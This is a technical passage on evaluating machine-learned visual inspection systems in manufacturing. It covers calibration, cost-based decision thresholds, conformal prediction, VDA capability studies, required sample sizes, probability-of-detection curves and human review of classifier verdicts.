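Fault scores are well calibrated if they match observed frequencies. For example, about 10% of images with a fault score of 0.10 should show faulty parts. Engineers check this by sorting labelled images into groups with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with its share of faulty parts. A reliability diagram plots this comparison.

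The expected calibration error (ECE) groups images by fault score and averages the gaps between each group's mean score and its actual fault rate, weighted by the number of images in each group. Suppose 900 images score 0.02 and 1% of them are faulty, while another 100 score 0.60 and 40% are faulty. The ECE is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20, or 0.029. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the fault score and y is 1 for a faulty part and 0 for a sound one. It equals 0.037 in this example, and lower values are better for both measures.

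Rožanec and colleagues point out that most images can fall into one or two ECE groups, which makes the measure less precise. This is a serious problem in inspection because, with ten groups of equal width, the group from 0 to 0.1 contains the scores of nearly all parts on a good production line, as well as the 0.4% threshold from the cost rule. The ECE could be tiny even if the probabilities near that threshold were wrong by a factor of five. Good calibration also doesn't mean that a classifier can find faults. If 0.5% of parts are faulty, a model that gives every part a score of 0.005 has an ECE of zero but cannot tell faulty parts from good ones.

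Engineers can correct poor calibration without retraining the network. Platt scaling replaces the score s with

σ(a + b × logit(s)), where logit(s) = ln[s/(1 − s)] and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The software fits a and b to labelled images not used in training. Two-class temperature scaling sets a to zero and b to 1/T, so with T = 2, a score of 0.80 becomes 0.67. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases instead of a smooth curve, which makes it more flexible, but it needs more data.

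Platt and temperature scaling normally keep the images in the same order by score, so they don't change the AUROC. If engineers chose the threshold by counting costs on validation images, scaling also doesn't change which images trigger an alarm, as long as the engineers convert the threshold to the new scale. Calibration is most useful when costs or prevalence change, or when staff need to know which cases are doubtful.

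### Calibration in five inspection tasks

In their October 2026 experiments, Megahed and Chen used Platt scaling on CLIP and on the structured decision models Jev and Clef-Flash. CLIP's original scores clustered near 0.5 for sound and defective items alike, even on tasks where it separated them well. Calibration reduced the Brier score in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The table shows the AUROC, Brier score and ECE after calibration:

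| Task | Jev | Clef-Flash | CLIP with more examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal pan surfaces | 1.000, 0.056, 0.205 | 1.000, 0.096, 0.249 | 0.999, 0.183, 0.290 |
| Plastic flow in 3D printing | 0.826, 0.193, 0.134 | 0.799, 0.191, 0.091 | 0.775, 0.232, 0.180 |
| Textiles | 0.995, 0.034, 0.080 | 0.911, 0.116, 0.064 | 0.998, 0.029, 0.080 |
| Missing staples on car pipes | 0.994, 0.043, 0.108 | 1.000, 0.027, 0.108 | 0.631, 0.249, 0.118 |
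| Simulated metal microstructure | 0.959, 0.075, 0.059 | 0.924, 0.106, 0.078 | 0.990, 0.061, 0.119 |

Half the test images showed defects, so answering 0.5 every time would give a Brier score of 0.25. CLIP's Brier score for missing staples was barely better than that. Yet CLIP's ECE on this task was lower than Jev's on the pans, where Jev classified all 78 images correctly. Jev's scores on the pans were underconfident, at about 0.2 away from 0 or 1 on average.

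Calibration can also lower accuracy. On the pan task, it misplaced CLIP's threshold, reducing accuracy from 91.0% to 64.1%. The pan task was the only one without a separate set of calibration images.

A factory could not use even the good probabilities directly, because the calibration sets were also half defective. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the odds of a fault are 199 times lower than in those sets, so a calibrated score of 0.5 means a fault probability of about 0.5%. If a missed fault costs 500 euros and a wrongly rejected part costs 2 euros, the plant should reject parts that score above 0.44. The researchers' threshold of 0.5 is close to this, but it could be far off with other costs or another prevalence.

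### Sending uncertain images to a person

Many systems refer images with unclear scores to an inspector. *RobustDefect-LLM* does this when the highest class score is below 0.90 or the two highest are less than 0.10 apart. In a test on 270 images of steel defects, it referred 237, although the classifier had labelled 268 of the 270 correctly. All 223 images with a top score between 0.60 and 0.90 were correct, so the scores were much too low. Both errors were among the 14 images below 0.60, so a threshold of 0.60 would have caught them by referring only those images, but the researchers could only know this after the test. Calibrating the scores on validation images would probably have avoided most of the unnecessary referrals.

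The cost rule extends easily to a third option. Chen and Zeng (2026), in *Trustworthy Abnormality Detection from Welding Images Through Class-Conditional Conformal Learning*, use costs from a public weld-inspection challenge. Passing a defective weld costs 3,000 units and rejecting a sound one costs 30. Correct decisions cost a little too: 0.4 for passing a sound weld and 26.4 for rejecting a defective one. Asking a person costs 20 if the weld is sound and 41 if it is defective. The average cost of each action is then:

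- Pass: 0.4 + 2,999.6p
- Reject: 30 − 3.6p
- Ask a person: 20 + 21p

Passing a part is cheapest when p, the probability that it is defective, is below about 0.7%, and rejecting it is cheapest when p is above about 41%. In between, the system should ask a person. If asking cost ten times as much, it would never be worthwhile, and the system should reject every part with p above about 1%. These figures assume that the person is always right, but real inspectors make mistakes.

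Estievenart and colleagues set two thresholds for anomaly scores, which are not probabilities. They try many pairs of thresholds on labelled images and keep those that pass a statistical test showing that a chosen error rate stays below a limit. They make the test stricter when they try more pairs, because some would otherwise pass by luck. They then choose the remaining pair with the lowest sum of miss, false-alarm and referral rates. If no pair passes, the system refers every image. Tests of this kind normally assume independent images, so thermal images taken minutes apart probably provide weaker assurance than the same number of independent images.

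### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses labelled images to decide which cases are uncertain. It returns a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. Dekhovich, Smith and Soloviev (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Feedback Loop Diagnosis*, give the basic procedure, which has four steps:

1. Choose a measure of how badly a label fits an image. A common choice is 1 minus the classifier's score for that label.
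2. Calculate this misfit for the true label of each of n calibration images, which must be separate from the training images.
3. Choose an error level α and sort the misfits from smallest to largest. The limit is the misfit in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new image, keep every label whose misfit is no greater than the limit.

With 99 calibration images and α = 10%, the limit is the 90th smallest misfit. Suppose this limit is 0.60. An image with a fault score of 0.10 has a misfit of 0.10 for "sound" and 0.90 for "faulty", so its set contains only "sound". An image with a fault score of 0.50 keeps both labels. If the limit were 0.35, that image would keep neither. The plant acts on images whose sets contain one label and refers the rest.

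The set contains the true label with a probability of at least 1 − α. For example, with 99 calibration images and α = 0.1, the new image's misfit is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This guarantee holds for any classifier, however inaccurate, provided only that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely.

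This guarantee applies to all the sets together, not separately to the single-label sets that the plant acts on. Sets that contain both labels are always right, so all the errors fall on the single-label sets. If these make up only 20% of the total and α = 10%, up to half of them could be wrong.

The guarantee is also an average over sound and faulty parts, so when faults are rare, a system that labels every part "sound" can meet it. Class-conditional conformal prediction solves this by calculating a separate limit for each class, but it needs enough images of faulty parts. With n such images, the lowest useful α for the faulty class is 1/(n + 1), which is 4% for 24 images.

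Rare and severe types of defect can still go uncovered within the faulty class. Combes, Coeurjolly and Dervillé (2026), in *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control*, studied a related method that limits the average share of an object's area that a system fails to mark. Two of them work for the tyre maker Michelin, but they tested the method on medical and street images. On the street images, with a limit of 10%, the standard method missed 18.7% in the worst group of images. Separate thresholds for each group reduced this to 10.2%, but some groups had so few calibration images that the system marked about 51 times the true area on average. A single threshold weighted towards rare, important groups missed 10.1% and marked about seven times the true area.

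An uncertain set can also be a reason to take another measurement. Dekhovich and colleagues simulated scanning semiconductor wafers one patch at a time. Their system stops scanning when every type of defect has only one possible verdict left, present or absent. This reduced scanning time by about 40%, with an accuracy of 98.4%. They note that the exact guarantee no longer holds, because their final limits change when scanning stops.

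### A comparison on weld images

Chen and Zeng compared several decision rules on 4,552 weld images, 100 of them defective. They trained one network in the ordinary way and another with extra weight on the rare defects. On their own, the networks found 50% and 91% of the defects. The table shows the average cost per image, first with the challenge's referral costs and then with referral costing ten times as much:

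| Decision rule | Ordinary network | Weighted network |
|---|---|---|
| Network's own verdict | 33.9, 33.9 | 7.5, 7.5 |
| Cost rule with referral | 9.4, 11.3 | 9.2, 10.5 |
| Conformal, refer if uncertain | 8.0, 23.4 | 5.3, 17.1 |
| Class-conditional conformal, refer if uncertain | 8.0, 15.6 | 5.9, 17.5 |
| Conformal, cost rule if uncertain | 9.4, 11.3 | 5.4, 5.9 |
| Class-conditional conformal, cost rule if uncertain | 9.2, 9.6 | 5.9, 6.5 |

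The cost rule reduced the ordinary network's costs by about 70% without retraining, but increased those of the weighted network, whose fault scores were inflated. When referral was expensive, the rule reduced the weighted network's misses from about nine defective welds to three, but the reported costs imply that it also rejected about a quarter of the sound welds.

Temperature scaling did not solve this, and it raised the cost rule's average cost by 0.6 across eight test settings. Chen and Zeng suggest that a single temperature mostly fits the sound welds, which are 45 times as common, and distorts the probabilities of the rare defects. A plant should therefore check whether calibration reduces its costs, not only whether it improves a calibration score.

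When referral cost ten times the normal price, plain conformal prediction on the ordinary network labelled only 6.9% of the defective welds as defective, compared with 86.9% for the class-conditional version. The costs imply that the plain version passed only about 12% of the defective welds as sound and referred most of the others. Those referrals made up a large part of its cost.

No rule was best in every column, and with only 100 defective welds, the small differences mean little. The clearest result is that conformal prediction alone becomes expensive when referrals are expensive, because it ignores cost. Applying the cost rule to the uncertain cases largely fixes this.

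### When conditions change

Conformal prediction loses its guarantee when new images differ from the calibration images. The score limit is fixed, so if a dimmer lamp lowers the scores of correct labels, more of them drop out of the prediction sets. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that a change in the mix of classes can be enough to break the guarantee. Suppose the sets contain the true label for 91% of sound parts but only 20% of faulty ones. If 0.5% of parts are faulty, the sets contain the true label for 90.6% of all parts, which meets a 90% target. In a batch with 20% faulty parts, that figure falls to 76.8%. Separate limits for each class protect against a change in the mix alone, but not against a change in the images themselves.

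The loss of coverage after a shift in the data is hard to predict. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) followed eight classification tasks on supply-chain data through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the true label, fell by less than 1% in some tasks and by more than 70% in others. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight tasks, but their results were almost unrelated to the size of the drop.

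The remedy is to recalibrate on labelled images from the new conditions, but this cannot make a poor classifier useful. Mei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests*, trained networks on signal images from one public bearing collection and tested them on another. With four classes, accuracy was only 24% to 36%. After calibration on labelled images from the second collection, the prediction sets met the 90% coverage target, but they contained an average of 3.0 to 3.8 of the four labels. Without any classifier, listing all four labels for a random 90% of images and none for the rest would also meet the target, with an average of 3.6 labels per image.

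Mei and colleagues also claim that their method keeps the false-alarm rate below α, but this doesn't follow from their decision rule. The rule reports a fault whenever the set contains any fault label, even if it also contains "normal". Since only one of the four labels is "normal", every set with two or more labels raises an alarm. A plant using this rule would send technicians to most of its healthy machines.

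## Proving performance before release

After setting the threshold, a plant has to decide whether the system is good enough to inspect parts on its own. Manufacturers decide this with a capability study, a planned test of the whole inspection process. They have long done such studies on gauges that measure a length or diameter. Proving capability is harder for systems that only sort parts into classes, mainly because the test needs many more faulty parts.

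### How it differs from a machine-learning test

A machine-learning test runs stored images through a classifier and reports a score such as the AUROC. A capability study runs real parts through the finished station, with the feeder, lamp, camera, software and threshold all fixed, and decides whether the station passes. A test on stored images can miss problems with the station. For example, someone who photographs test parts one at a time will tend to place them carefully, whereas the feeder may deliver them slightly crooked. A reject arm that fires late will also remove the wrong part, however good the classifier is.

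Most parts in a random sample from the line are easy to classify, so a capability study adds borderline parts, where errors are most likely. The study may also run parts through the inspection system several times, because inconsistent results for the same part are a weakness even if most are correct.

The plant and the supplier agree on the highest acceptable miss rate and false-alarm rate before the test. VDA, the German car industry association, derives these limits from the quality of the production process and the customer's requirements. If 0.5% of parts are faulty and the customer accepts 50 faulty parts per million, the system may miss at most 1% of the faulty parts. If the share of faulty parts rises to 2%, a system that misses 1% of them lets through 200 per million, so the limit is valid only for the fault rate used to calculate it.

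### The steps in VDA's guide

The most detailed public guidance on such studies is VDA's *Volume 5.3 Capability of Optical Sensors and Image Processing Systems* (2024), a non-binding recommendation that also covers machine-learned software. The recommended effort depends on how serious a wrong verdict would be and how likely one is. Beuth, one of the VDA project's leaders, writes in *Schärfer sehen und genauer messen* (2026) that the plant needs statistical evidence from medium risk upwards.

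The draft's chapter on classifying systems has six phases:

1. **Feasibility study.** The plant lists the kinds of fault, their limits and the conditions on the line, then tries out cameras and lighting on sample parts. For a medium-risk task, experts can give an opinion instead if errors are unlikely and they have proved a similar set-up before.
2. **Preparation.** The plant analyses the risk, chooses a statistical procedure, sets the limits and specifies the reference lot of parts with known true state.
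3. **Preliminary release.** The system has to meet the requirements on a first version of the lot.
4. **Trial in production.** The system runs on the line, if necessary alongside a reliable inspection of every part, which VDA calls a safe launch. Errors and overlooked kinds of fault lead to a corrected reference lot and sometimes to stricter limits.
5. **Final release.** The system takes the agreed test on the corrected lot.
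6. **Continuing checks.** The plant keeps testing the system until it retires it.

The trial in production is valuable because it exposes the system to faults that nobody anticipated. But it reveals only the misses that the parallel inspection catches. If people do that inspection, both they and the system may miss a faint defect, leaving no record of it.

For continuing checks, the draft suggests feeding in known parts each shift, watching the reject rate and scores, monitoring the lamp and focus, and comparing verdicts with manual inspection. Engineers call the deliberately faulty parts "red rabbits". They are good for detecting a dead lamp but poor for detecting a gradual decline. If the miss rate on such parts rose from 1% to 5%, a system tested with five red rabbits per shift would still reject all five in 77% of shifts.

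### What belongs in the reference lot

The VDA draft sorts candidate parts by how certain their true state is. Some are clearly sound or clearly faulty. Others are limit samples, which lie at the edge of a class but still get the same classification from expert examiners every time. A third group is so ambiguous that the examiners disagree with one another or with their own earlier verdicts. Only the first two groups go into the lot, because nobody could say whether the system had classified an ambiguous part correctly.

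Leaving ambiguous parts out of the test is reasonable, but the results will then overstate how well the system performs on the line, where such parts turn up. The draft suggests testing them separately and, if necessary, adjusting the system to reject them as a precaution.

As with any test set, engineers must not use the lot in development. They also have to store the parts so that their appearance doesn't change, since a rusty scratch is easier to see than a fresh one. VDA says the lot should be much larger for a machine-learned system than for one with written rules, because the machine-learned system's results are less reliable at first.

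Faulty parts from production provide the best evidence, but there are often too few of them. Engineers can fill the gaps with deliberately damaged parts and synthetic images, and can reproduce these at several sites. But according to the draft, this evidence gets weaker the less realistic the parts and images are, and synthetic images also don't test the camera or the lighting.

Statistics cannot correct for unrepresentative test parts, because the calculations are valid only if the faults in those parts are a random sample of the faults the system will meet. If a system catches 299 scratches that a technician made with the same steel needle, the plant has good evidence that it can catch scratches made with that needle, but not necessarily those that occur in production.

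Even real faulty parts can be a biased sample. Most plants collect them from the rejects of their existing inspection, so the sample lacks the faults that this inspection misses. Parts from customer returns or destructive tests help supply those missing faults.

### How many faulty parts the test needs

Suppose a system's true miss rate is p and the plant tests n faulty parts. If the results are independent, the chance that the system catches all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The plant wants this chance to be at most 5% if p is as high as the limit, so that a bad system rarely passes:

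(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For a limit of 1%, this is 2.996/0.01005, or 298.1, so the plant needs 299 faulty parts without a miss. If it allows one miss, it has to add the chance of exactly one, and the condition becomes (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05. The table gives the results for several limits:

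| Miss rate to rule out with 95% confidence | Faulty parts, no miss allowed | Faulty parts, one miss allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

When the limit p is small, the first column is close to 3/p. If 0.5% of parts are faulty, a plant would have to inspect about 60,000 parts to find 299 faulty ones, and about 600,000 to find 2,995. The same formula applies to false alarms, which are much easier to test because sound parts are plentiful.

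The formula also shows how much a finished test has proved. The Bosch system for fuel injector needles rejected all 104 faulty needles in its test, which rules out a miss rate above about 2.8%.

Good systems can also fail a test that allows no misses. A system with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass the 299-part test only 22% of the time. One with a miss rate of 0.1% would pass it 74% of the time, and would pass the larger test, which allows one miss, 92% of the time. A supplier who is confident in the system should therefore prefer the larger test.

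Repeating a failed test weakens the proof. If a plant gives a system with a 1% miss rate five attempts, each with 299 new faulty parts, the chance that it passes at least once is about 23%.

### Many images of few parts

Reaching 299 by taking ten photographs of each of 30 faulty parts weakens the test. Suppose 5% of faulty parts have a defect that the system never detects. There is a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) that none of the 30 parts has such a defect, so the system could catch the fault in all 300 photographs even though its true miss rate is at least 5%. If the system always classifies all ten photographs of a part the same way, nine of them add no information, and the test rules out only miss rates above 9.5%.

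The same problem arises when several people examine the same flaws. Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, point out that four inspectors examining the same 100 flaws provide less information than one inspector examining 400 different flaws. In their experiment, five people each searched simulated X-ray images containing 105 weld cracks twice, about a week apart. Differences between the cracks caused more of the variation in the results than differences between inspectors or between viewings.

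This study used human inspectors, but its conclusion probably applies even more strongly to classifiers. A person may notice a crack on the second viewing that they had missed on the first, whereas a fixed network normally gives the same image the same score every time.

### Choosing a statistical procedure

Counting misses against a fixed limit is one form of hypothesis test. VDI/VDE/VDMA 2632 Part 3, a guideline from three German engineering and industry associations, covers acceptance tests for image-processing systems that classify parts. VDI (2017) says these systems vary so much that a general scheme is hardly possible, so the guideline suggests procedures and gives examples for buyers and suppliers. Part 3.1 describes several methods for testing classification performance.

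The VDA draft takes an example from Part 3.1 in which the supplier promises a miss rate of 1% and the buyer wants to rule out 3%. They test 521 faulty parts, and the system passes if it misses no more than nine. A system with a true miss rate of 3% then passes about 5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 1% passes about 96% of the time. This shares the risk fairly, but a system with a true rate of 2% would still pass about 40% of the time.

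Two other procedures need fewer parts because they use the scores as well as the verdicts. The first, called discriminatory power, checks whether the scores of sound and faulty parts are far enough apart, given how much the scores vary between tests. It does not work if the two ranges of scores overlap. The draft cites a minimum of 25 parts per class, each tested twice.

The second procedure fits a curve, such as a normal distribution, to at least 50 scores per class and estimates the error rates from its tails. Suppose 50 faulty parts have an average score of 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the threshold is 25. The threshold is then 2.5 standard deviations below the average, which implies a miss rate of 0.6%. Allowing for the small sample, the true rate could be as high as about 2%. If the test only counted misses, finding none among the same 50 parts would rule out only miss rates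 above 5.8%.

However, this saving depends entirely on the shape of the curve. If one faulty part in 50 has a kind of defect that the classifier barely responds to, that part will score far lower than the curve predicts, and a sample of 50 faulty parts has a 36% chance of containing none like it. Learned classifiers often fail in this way, so it is safer to use the fitted curve as an early estimate and count misses for the final release.

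VDA also allows Fleiss' kappa. But with equal numbers of sound and faulty parts, a system that raises no false alarms and misses 10% of the faulty parts still reaches a kappa of 0.9, which the draft describes as acceptable.

### The chance of detecting a flaw of a given size

A single miss rate depends on how large the flaws in the reference lot happen to be. A probability-of-detection (POD) curve avoids this by giving the chance of finding a flaw of each size. Engineers test flaws of known size, record each as a hit or a miss, and fit a curve. A common choice for a flaw of size a is

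POD(a) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁ ln a)),

where the software picks b₀ and b₁ to make the observed hits and misses as likely as possible.

In *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026) fitted such a curve to a neural network that draws boxes around cracks. They used 239 photographs kept out of the training data, in which inspectors had marked the crack's length on the steel. With a very low threshold of 0.01, the network missed about 10% of the cracks and raised false alarms in 20% of the images. For lengths in millimetres, the fit gave b₀ = −1.890 and b₁ = 0.858.

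The table compares this curve with two published curves for human inspectors. One comes from a recommendation by DNV GL, a company that certifies ships and offshore structures, and the other from a 2019 study by Campbell and others of bridge inspectors.

| Crack length | Network | Inspectors, DNV GL | Inspectors, Campbell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 52% | 22% | 42% |
| 50 mm | 81% | 57% | 62% |
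| 100 mm | 89% | 72% | 81% |
| 300 mm | 95% | 88% | over 99% |

The last figure is an extrapolation, since Campbell's cracks were all shorter than 150 mm.

The network seems to do better than people on short cracks, but the comparison favours it. The photographs come from routine inspections, so they show cracks that inspectors had already found. The chalk or pen marks may also have helped the network, because it probably trained on other photographs where such marks appeared with a crack. The inspectors' curves don't include a false-alarm rate, so it is unclear whether people would have found more cracks if they, like the network, had been allowed to flag 20% of images wrongly.

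In a second fit that included image resolution, the chance of detecting a 50 mm crack rose from 32% at half a pixel per millimetre to 76% at three pixels and 95% at 17. Kompanets and colleagues also fitted separate curves for four ranges of resolution, using shrunken copies of the 239 photographs to get at least 60 images in each range. The copies show how lower resolution affects the detection of these cracks, but they don't add new cracks to the sample.

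Engineers often summarize a POD curve by a₉₀, the size at which the chance of detection reaches 90%. For this network it is about 117 mm. A stricter figure, a₉₀/₉₅, is the size at which the lower 95% confidence limit of the curve reaches 90%. A plant can check a single size directly by testing 29 different flaws of that size, all of which must be detected, as in the first row of the sample-size table. *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (2019) describes a₉₀/₉₅ as the typical measure of performance for methods that look for flaws without damaging the part. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021) traces the choice of 90% and 95% to aircraft maintenance and reports that its basis is arbitrary. A plant should therefore set its own figures according to the consequences of missing a flaw.

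The curve also depends on what counts as a detection. Kompanets and colleagues accepted a predicted box if its overlap with the true box was at least 20% of the area the two covered together, or if either box lay mostly inside the other. *Quantifying the effect of X-ray scattering for data generation* (2023) required an F1 score above 50% for the marked pixels. A looser rule raises the whole curve, so the plant has to set the rule before the test.

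Size is rarely the only thing that matters. In Xia and colleagues' images, hits and misses overlapped for cracks between about 15 and 40 µm deep, largely because the weld varied in thickness. Turning a very narrow crack by a few degrees can also make it vanish from an X-ray. Their model gives every inspection its own smallest detectable size, which varies with the flaw, the inspector, the pairing of the two and chance. If all four vary normally,

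POD(x) = Φ( (x − μ) / √(σ²flaw + σ²inspector + σ²pairing + σ²chance) ),

where μ is the average smallest detectable size and each σ is a standard deviation. As a made-up example, let μ be 25 µm, σ for the flaw 8 µm and the other three together 2 µm. The depth detected 90% of the time is then 25 + 1.28 × √68, or about 36 µm. An engineer who tested many copies of one average crack would see only the 2 µm and would arrive at about 28 µm.

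POD curves suit scratches, pores and cracks. They are no use for a missing staple or a wrong label, which have no meaningful size.

### The same part ten times

Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same equipment inspects the same part again under the same conditions. To test it, the operator should take the part out and put it back before each inspection, so that its position and angle vary as they do on the line. Running one stored image through the software ten times is a poor test, because the answer will nearly always be the same.

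Suppose three faulty parts each go through ten times:

| Part | Rejected | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | The defect is easy to detect |
| B | 7 of 10 | The score is near the threshold and changes with position |
| C | 0 of 10 | The classifier does not respond to this defect |

The system missed 13 of the 30 passes, or 43%, but the misses on parts B and C are different problems. A better holder or a second photograph might fix B, while C needs a change to the lighting, the training data or the threshold. The system gave the same wrong verdict on C every time, so a repeatability test cannot replace a test against known true states. Even the result for A is limited evidence, because a system that misses a part 20% of the time would still reject it ten times in a row about 11% of the time.

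The scores give more detail than the verdicts. Suppose a borderline faulty part averages 0.58 over ten passes, with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the threshold is 0.50. The average is then two standard deviations above the threshold, and if the scores are normally distributed, the system would miss the part on roughly 2% of passes. Running each limit sample ten times is therefore an easy way to find out which defects are at risk of being missed, although the repeat passes add nothing to the count of 299.

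A plant with several stations also has to test reproducibility, which is whether different stations or operators give the same result. Fang and Chen (2026), in *Measurement System R&R Analysis for Zero-Inflated Correlated Defect Counts*, explain why the usual gauge studies are poorly suited to optical inspection of semiconductor wafers. Those studies mostly assume continuous, normally distributed measurements, but a wafer inspection returns a count of defects that is usually zero, and different types of defect tend to occur together because they share a cause. Two stations can agree on nearly every wafer because most wafers have no defects. To compare stations, a plant should therefore use mainly wafers or parts with defects.

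### Two inspection stages in series

A plant may hope to reach a very low miss rate by inspecting every part twice. If stage 1 misses a share m₁ of the faulty parts, the share that gets past both stages is

m₁ × (the share of those missed parts that stage 2 also misses).

Suppose stage 1 misses a fraction m₁ of faulty parts and stage 2 misses a fraction m₂. The fraction that gets past both stages is m₁ × m₂ only if stage 2 detects the faulty parts that stage 1 missed as reliably as it detects the others. Two stages that each miss 5% would then let through 0.25% of the faulty parts.

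In two-stage inspection, the second stage usually gets the harder cases. Suppose 4% of faulty parts have a defect too faint for either camera, and each stage independently misses about 1% of the rest. Each stage then has a miss rate of about 5%, but together they miss about 4% of faulty parts, which is 16 times the 0.25% obtained by multiplying their miss rates. Adding the second stage lowers the miss rate by only about one percentage point and brings its own false alarms.

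The assumption of independence is attractive because it greatly reduces the testing needed. Showing directly that a system misses less than 0.1% of faulty parts takes a test of 2,995 faulty parts without a miss. A test of 94 faulty parts without a miss shows that one stage misses less than about 3.1%, and if two such stages miss parts independently, together they miss less than about 0.1% (3.1% of 3.1%). Without that assumption, running the same 94 parts through both stages without a miss shows only that less than about 3.1% of faulty parts get past both.

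According to the VDA draft, when a system checks several characteristics of one part and the decisions influence each other, the system's overall error rate does not follow directly from the error rates of the individual checks. For a neural network whose intermediate results engineers cannot access, the draft recommends testing the system as a whole with a large reference lot.

Inspection stages are more likely to fail on different parts if they rely on different physical effects, as when a leak test follows a camera. Two networks that process the same photograph are both affected by its glare and blur. The plant can check whether the stages fail on different parts by sending all its faulty parts through both, including those that stage 1 rejects, and counting how many faulty parts stage 2 catches that stage 1 missed.

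### Why an error rate is not a measurement uncertainty

A laboratory that measures a scratch reports a width and an uncertainty, for example 0.40 ± 0.10 mm. The uncertainty describes the range of values the width could reasonably have. The measurement is also traceable, meaning an unbroken chain of calibrations links the instrument to a recognized reference such as the metre.

A classifier's miss rate or F1 score measures how well it performed on a set of parts. These metrics do not give an uncertainty range for an individual part, and they cannot be traced through calibrations to a physical standard. Lanza and colleagues therefore argue that such metrics can indicate how reliable a classifier is but are not measurement uncertainty as defined in the GUM, the international guide on the subject. They add that most machine-learning models are trained as if their data were free of error, although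 the reference measurements and labels have their own uncertainties.

For a measuring instrument, VDA compares the expanded uncertainty U with the tolerance T (the permitted range of the dimension) and suggests that 2U/T should initially be no more than 15%. A classifier that returns only "sound" or "faulty" has no U, so its capability study has to count errors on hundreds of parts.

One way to bridge the gap is to have the model estimate a quantity and let a written rule compare it with the limit. If the result y is a function f of inputs x₁, x₂, … with independent uncertainties u(xᵢ), the GUM combines them as

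u(y)² = Σ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² u(xᵢ)².

Suppose a network measures a scratch as 4 pixels wide, with an uncertainty of 0.5 pixels, and each pixel covers 0.1 mm, with an uncertainty of 0.001 mm. The width is 0.40 mm, and its uncertainty is √(0.05² + 0.004²), or about 0.05 mm. Doubling this gives ±0.10 mm, the usual interval for roughly 95% confidence. If the drawing allows scratches up to 0.60 mm, the plant can accept only those measured at 0.50 mm or less. The range between 0.50 and 0.60 mm is called a guard band, and parts in it can go to a more precise instrument.

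An uncertainty figure such as 0.5 pixels is hard to establish. Lanza and colleagues describe a study of injection-moulded parts that separated two sources of uncertainty in a network's measurements. The researchers varied the camera settings to estimate the effect of the camera and its surroundings, and trained the network repeatedly to estimate the effect of the training data, including differences between the people who had labelled it. Other researchers have carried the uncertainty of each pixel through every layer of a network that classifies defect patterns on semiconductor wafers, to calculate the uncertainty of each class score. A small uncertainty means only that noise in the pixels would hardly change the score, and a wrong classification can have an equally small uncertainty.

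Lanza and colleagues also cite a proposal to judge models that predict a quantity with the same capability indices used for gauges. These indices would suit wear bands, scratches and gaps. For a stain, a missing staple or a wrongly assembled part, there is often no agreed quantity to measure, so the plant has to rely on error rates counted on a good reference lot.

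## Human review, monitoring and retraining in operation

A capability study measures a system once, with fixed settings and known parts. After release, lamps age, suppliers change and engineers eventually retrain the classifier, so the plant has to keep checking that the measured error rates still hold. Inspectors also check some of the classifier's decisions, for example by re-examining rejected parts or deciding the uncertain cases that the system refers to them. The parts that reach the customer therefore depend on both the classifier and the inspectors.

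### Circuit boards with and without heat maps

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, tested AI-assisted visual inspection at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. The final sample was 48 workers with an average of almost 14 years' experience. Each worker had 35 minutes to approve or reject the same 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of which showed missing, wrong or faulty components. All the workers saw an algorithm's quality score between 0 and 100 for each board. They knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the algorithm could make mistakes. A randomly chosen group also saw a heat map of the suspicious areas.

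| | Classifier alone | Workers with score | Workers with score and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 7.1% | 18.0% | 7.0% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.7% | 4.8% | 0.4% |
| Correct verdicts wrongly overruled | – | 6.5% | 1.4% |
| Wrong verdicts followed | – | 13.6% | 3.1% |

Workers who saw only the score did worse than the classifier would have done on its own. Adding heat maps raised workers' balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective boards and the share of sound boards judged correctly, from 88.6% to 96.3%. Workers took about five seconds per board with or without heat maps. No group worked without the classifier, so the experiment can't show whether seeing the score alone helped or hurt.

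The figures for wrong verdicts are based on only five of the 200 boards, since the classifier's error rates imply two misses and three false alarms. Workers with heat maps corrected nearly all of these errors but still missed about two defective boards each, so most of the boards they missed must have been ones the classifier had flagged. They raised fewer false alarms than the classifier alone but did not miss fewer defects. A plant could guard against such misses by requiring a second opinion or an electrical test before anyone passes a flagged board.

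The researchers also excluded two workers for obvious misbehaviour, which they defined as approving every board. That is reasonable in an experiment, but a plant has to deal with the defects such a worker lets through.

The same study tested 113 American radiologists on chest X-rays, with a weaker classifier that detected 71.4% of the images with lung lesions. Heat maps again raised the radiologists' balanced accuracy, from 79.1% to 83.8%, but they detected 90.4% of the images with lesions whether or not they had heat maps. They overruled 50.8% of the classifier's wrong predictions with heat maps and 57.7% without. The heat maps therefore seem to have made the radiologists accept the classifier's predictions more often, right or wrong.

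### Misplaced highlights and too much trust

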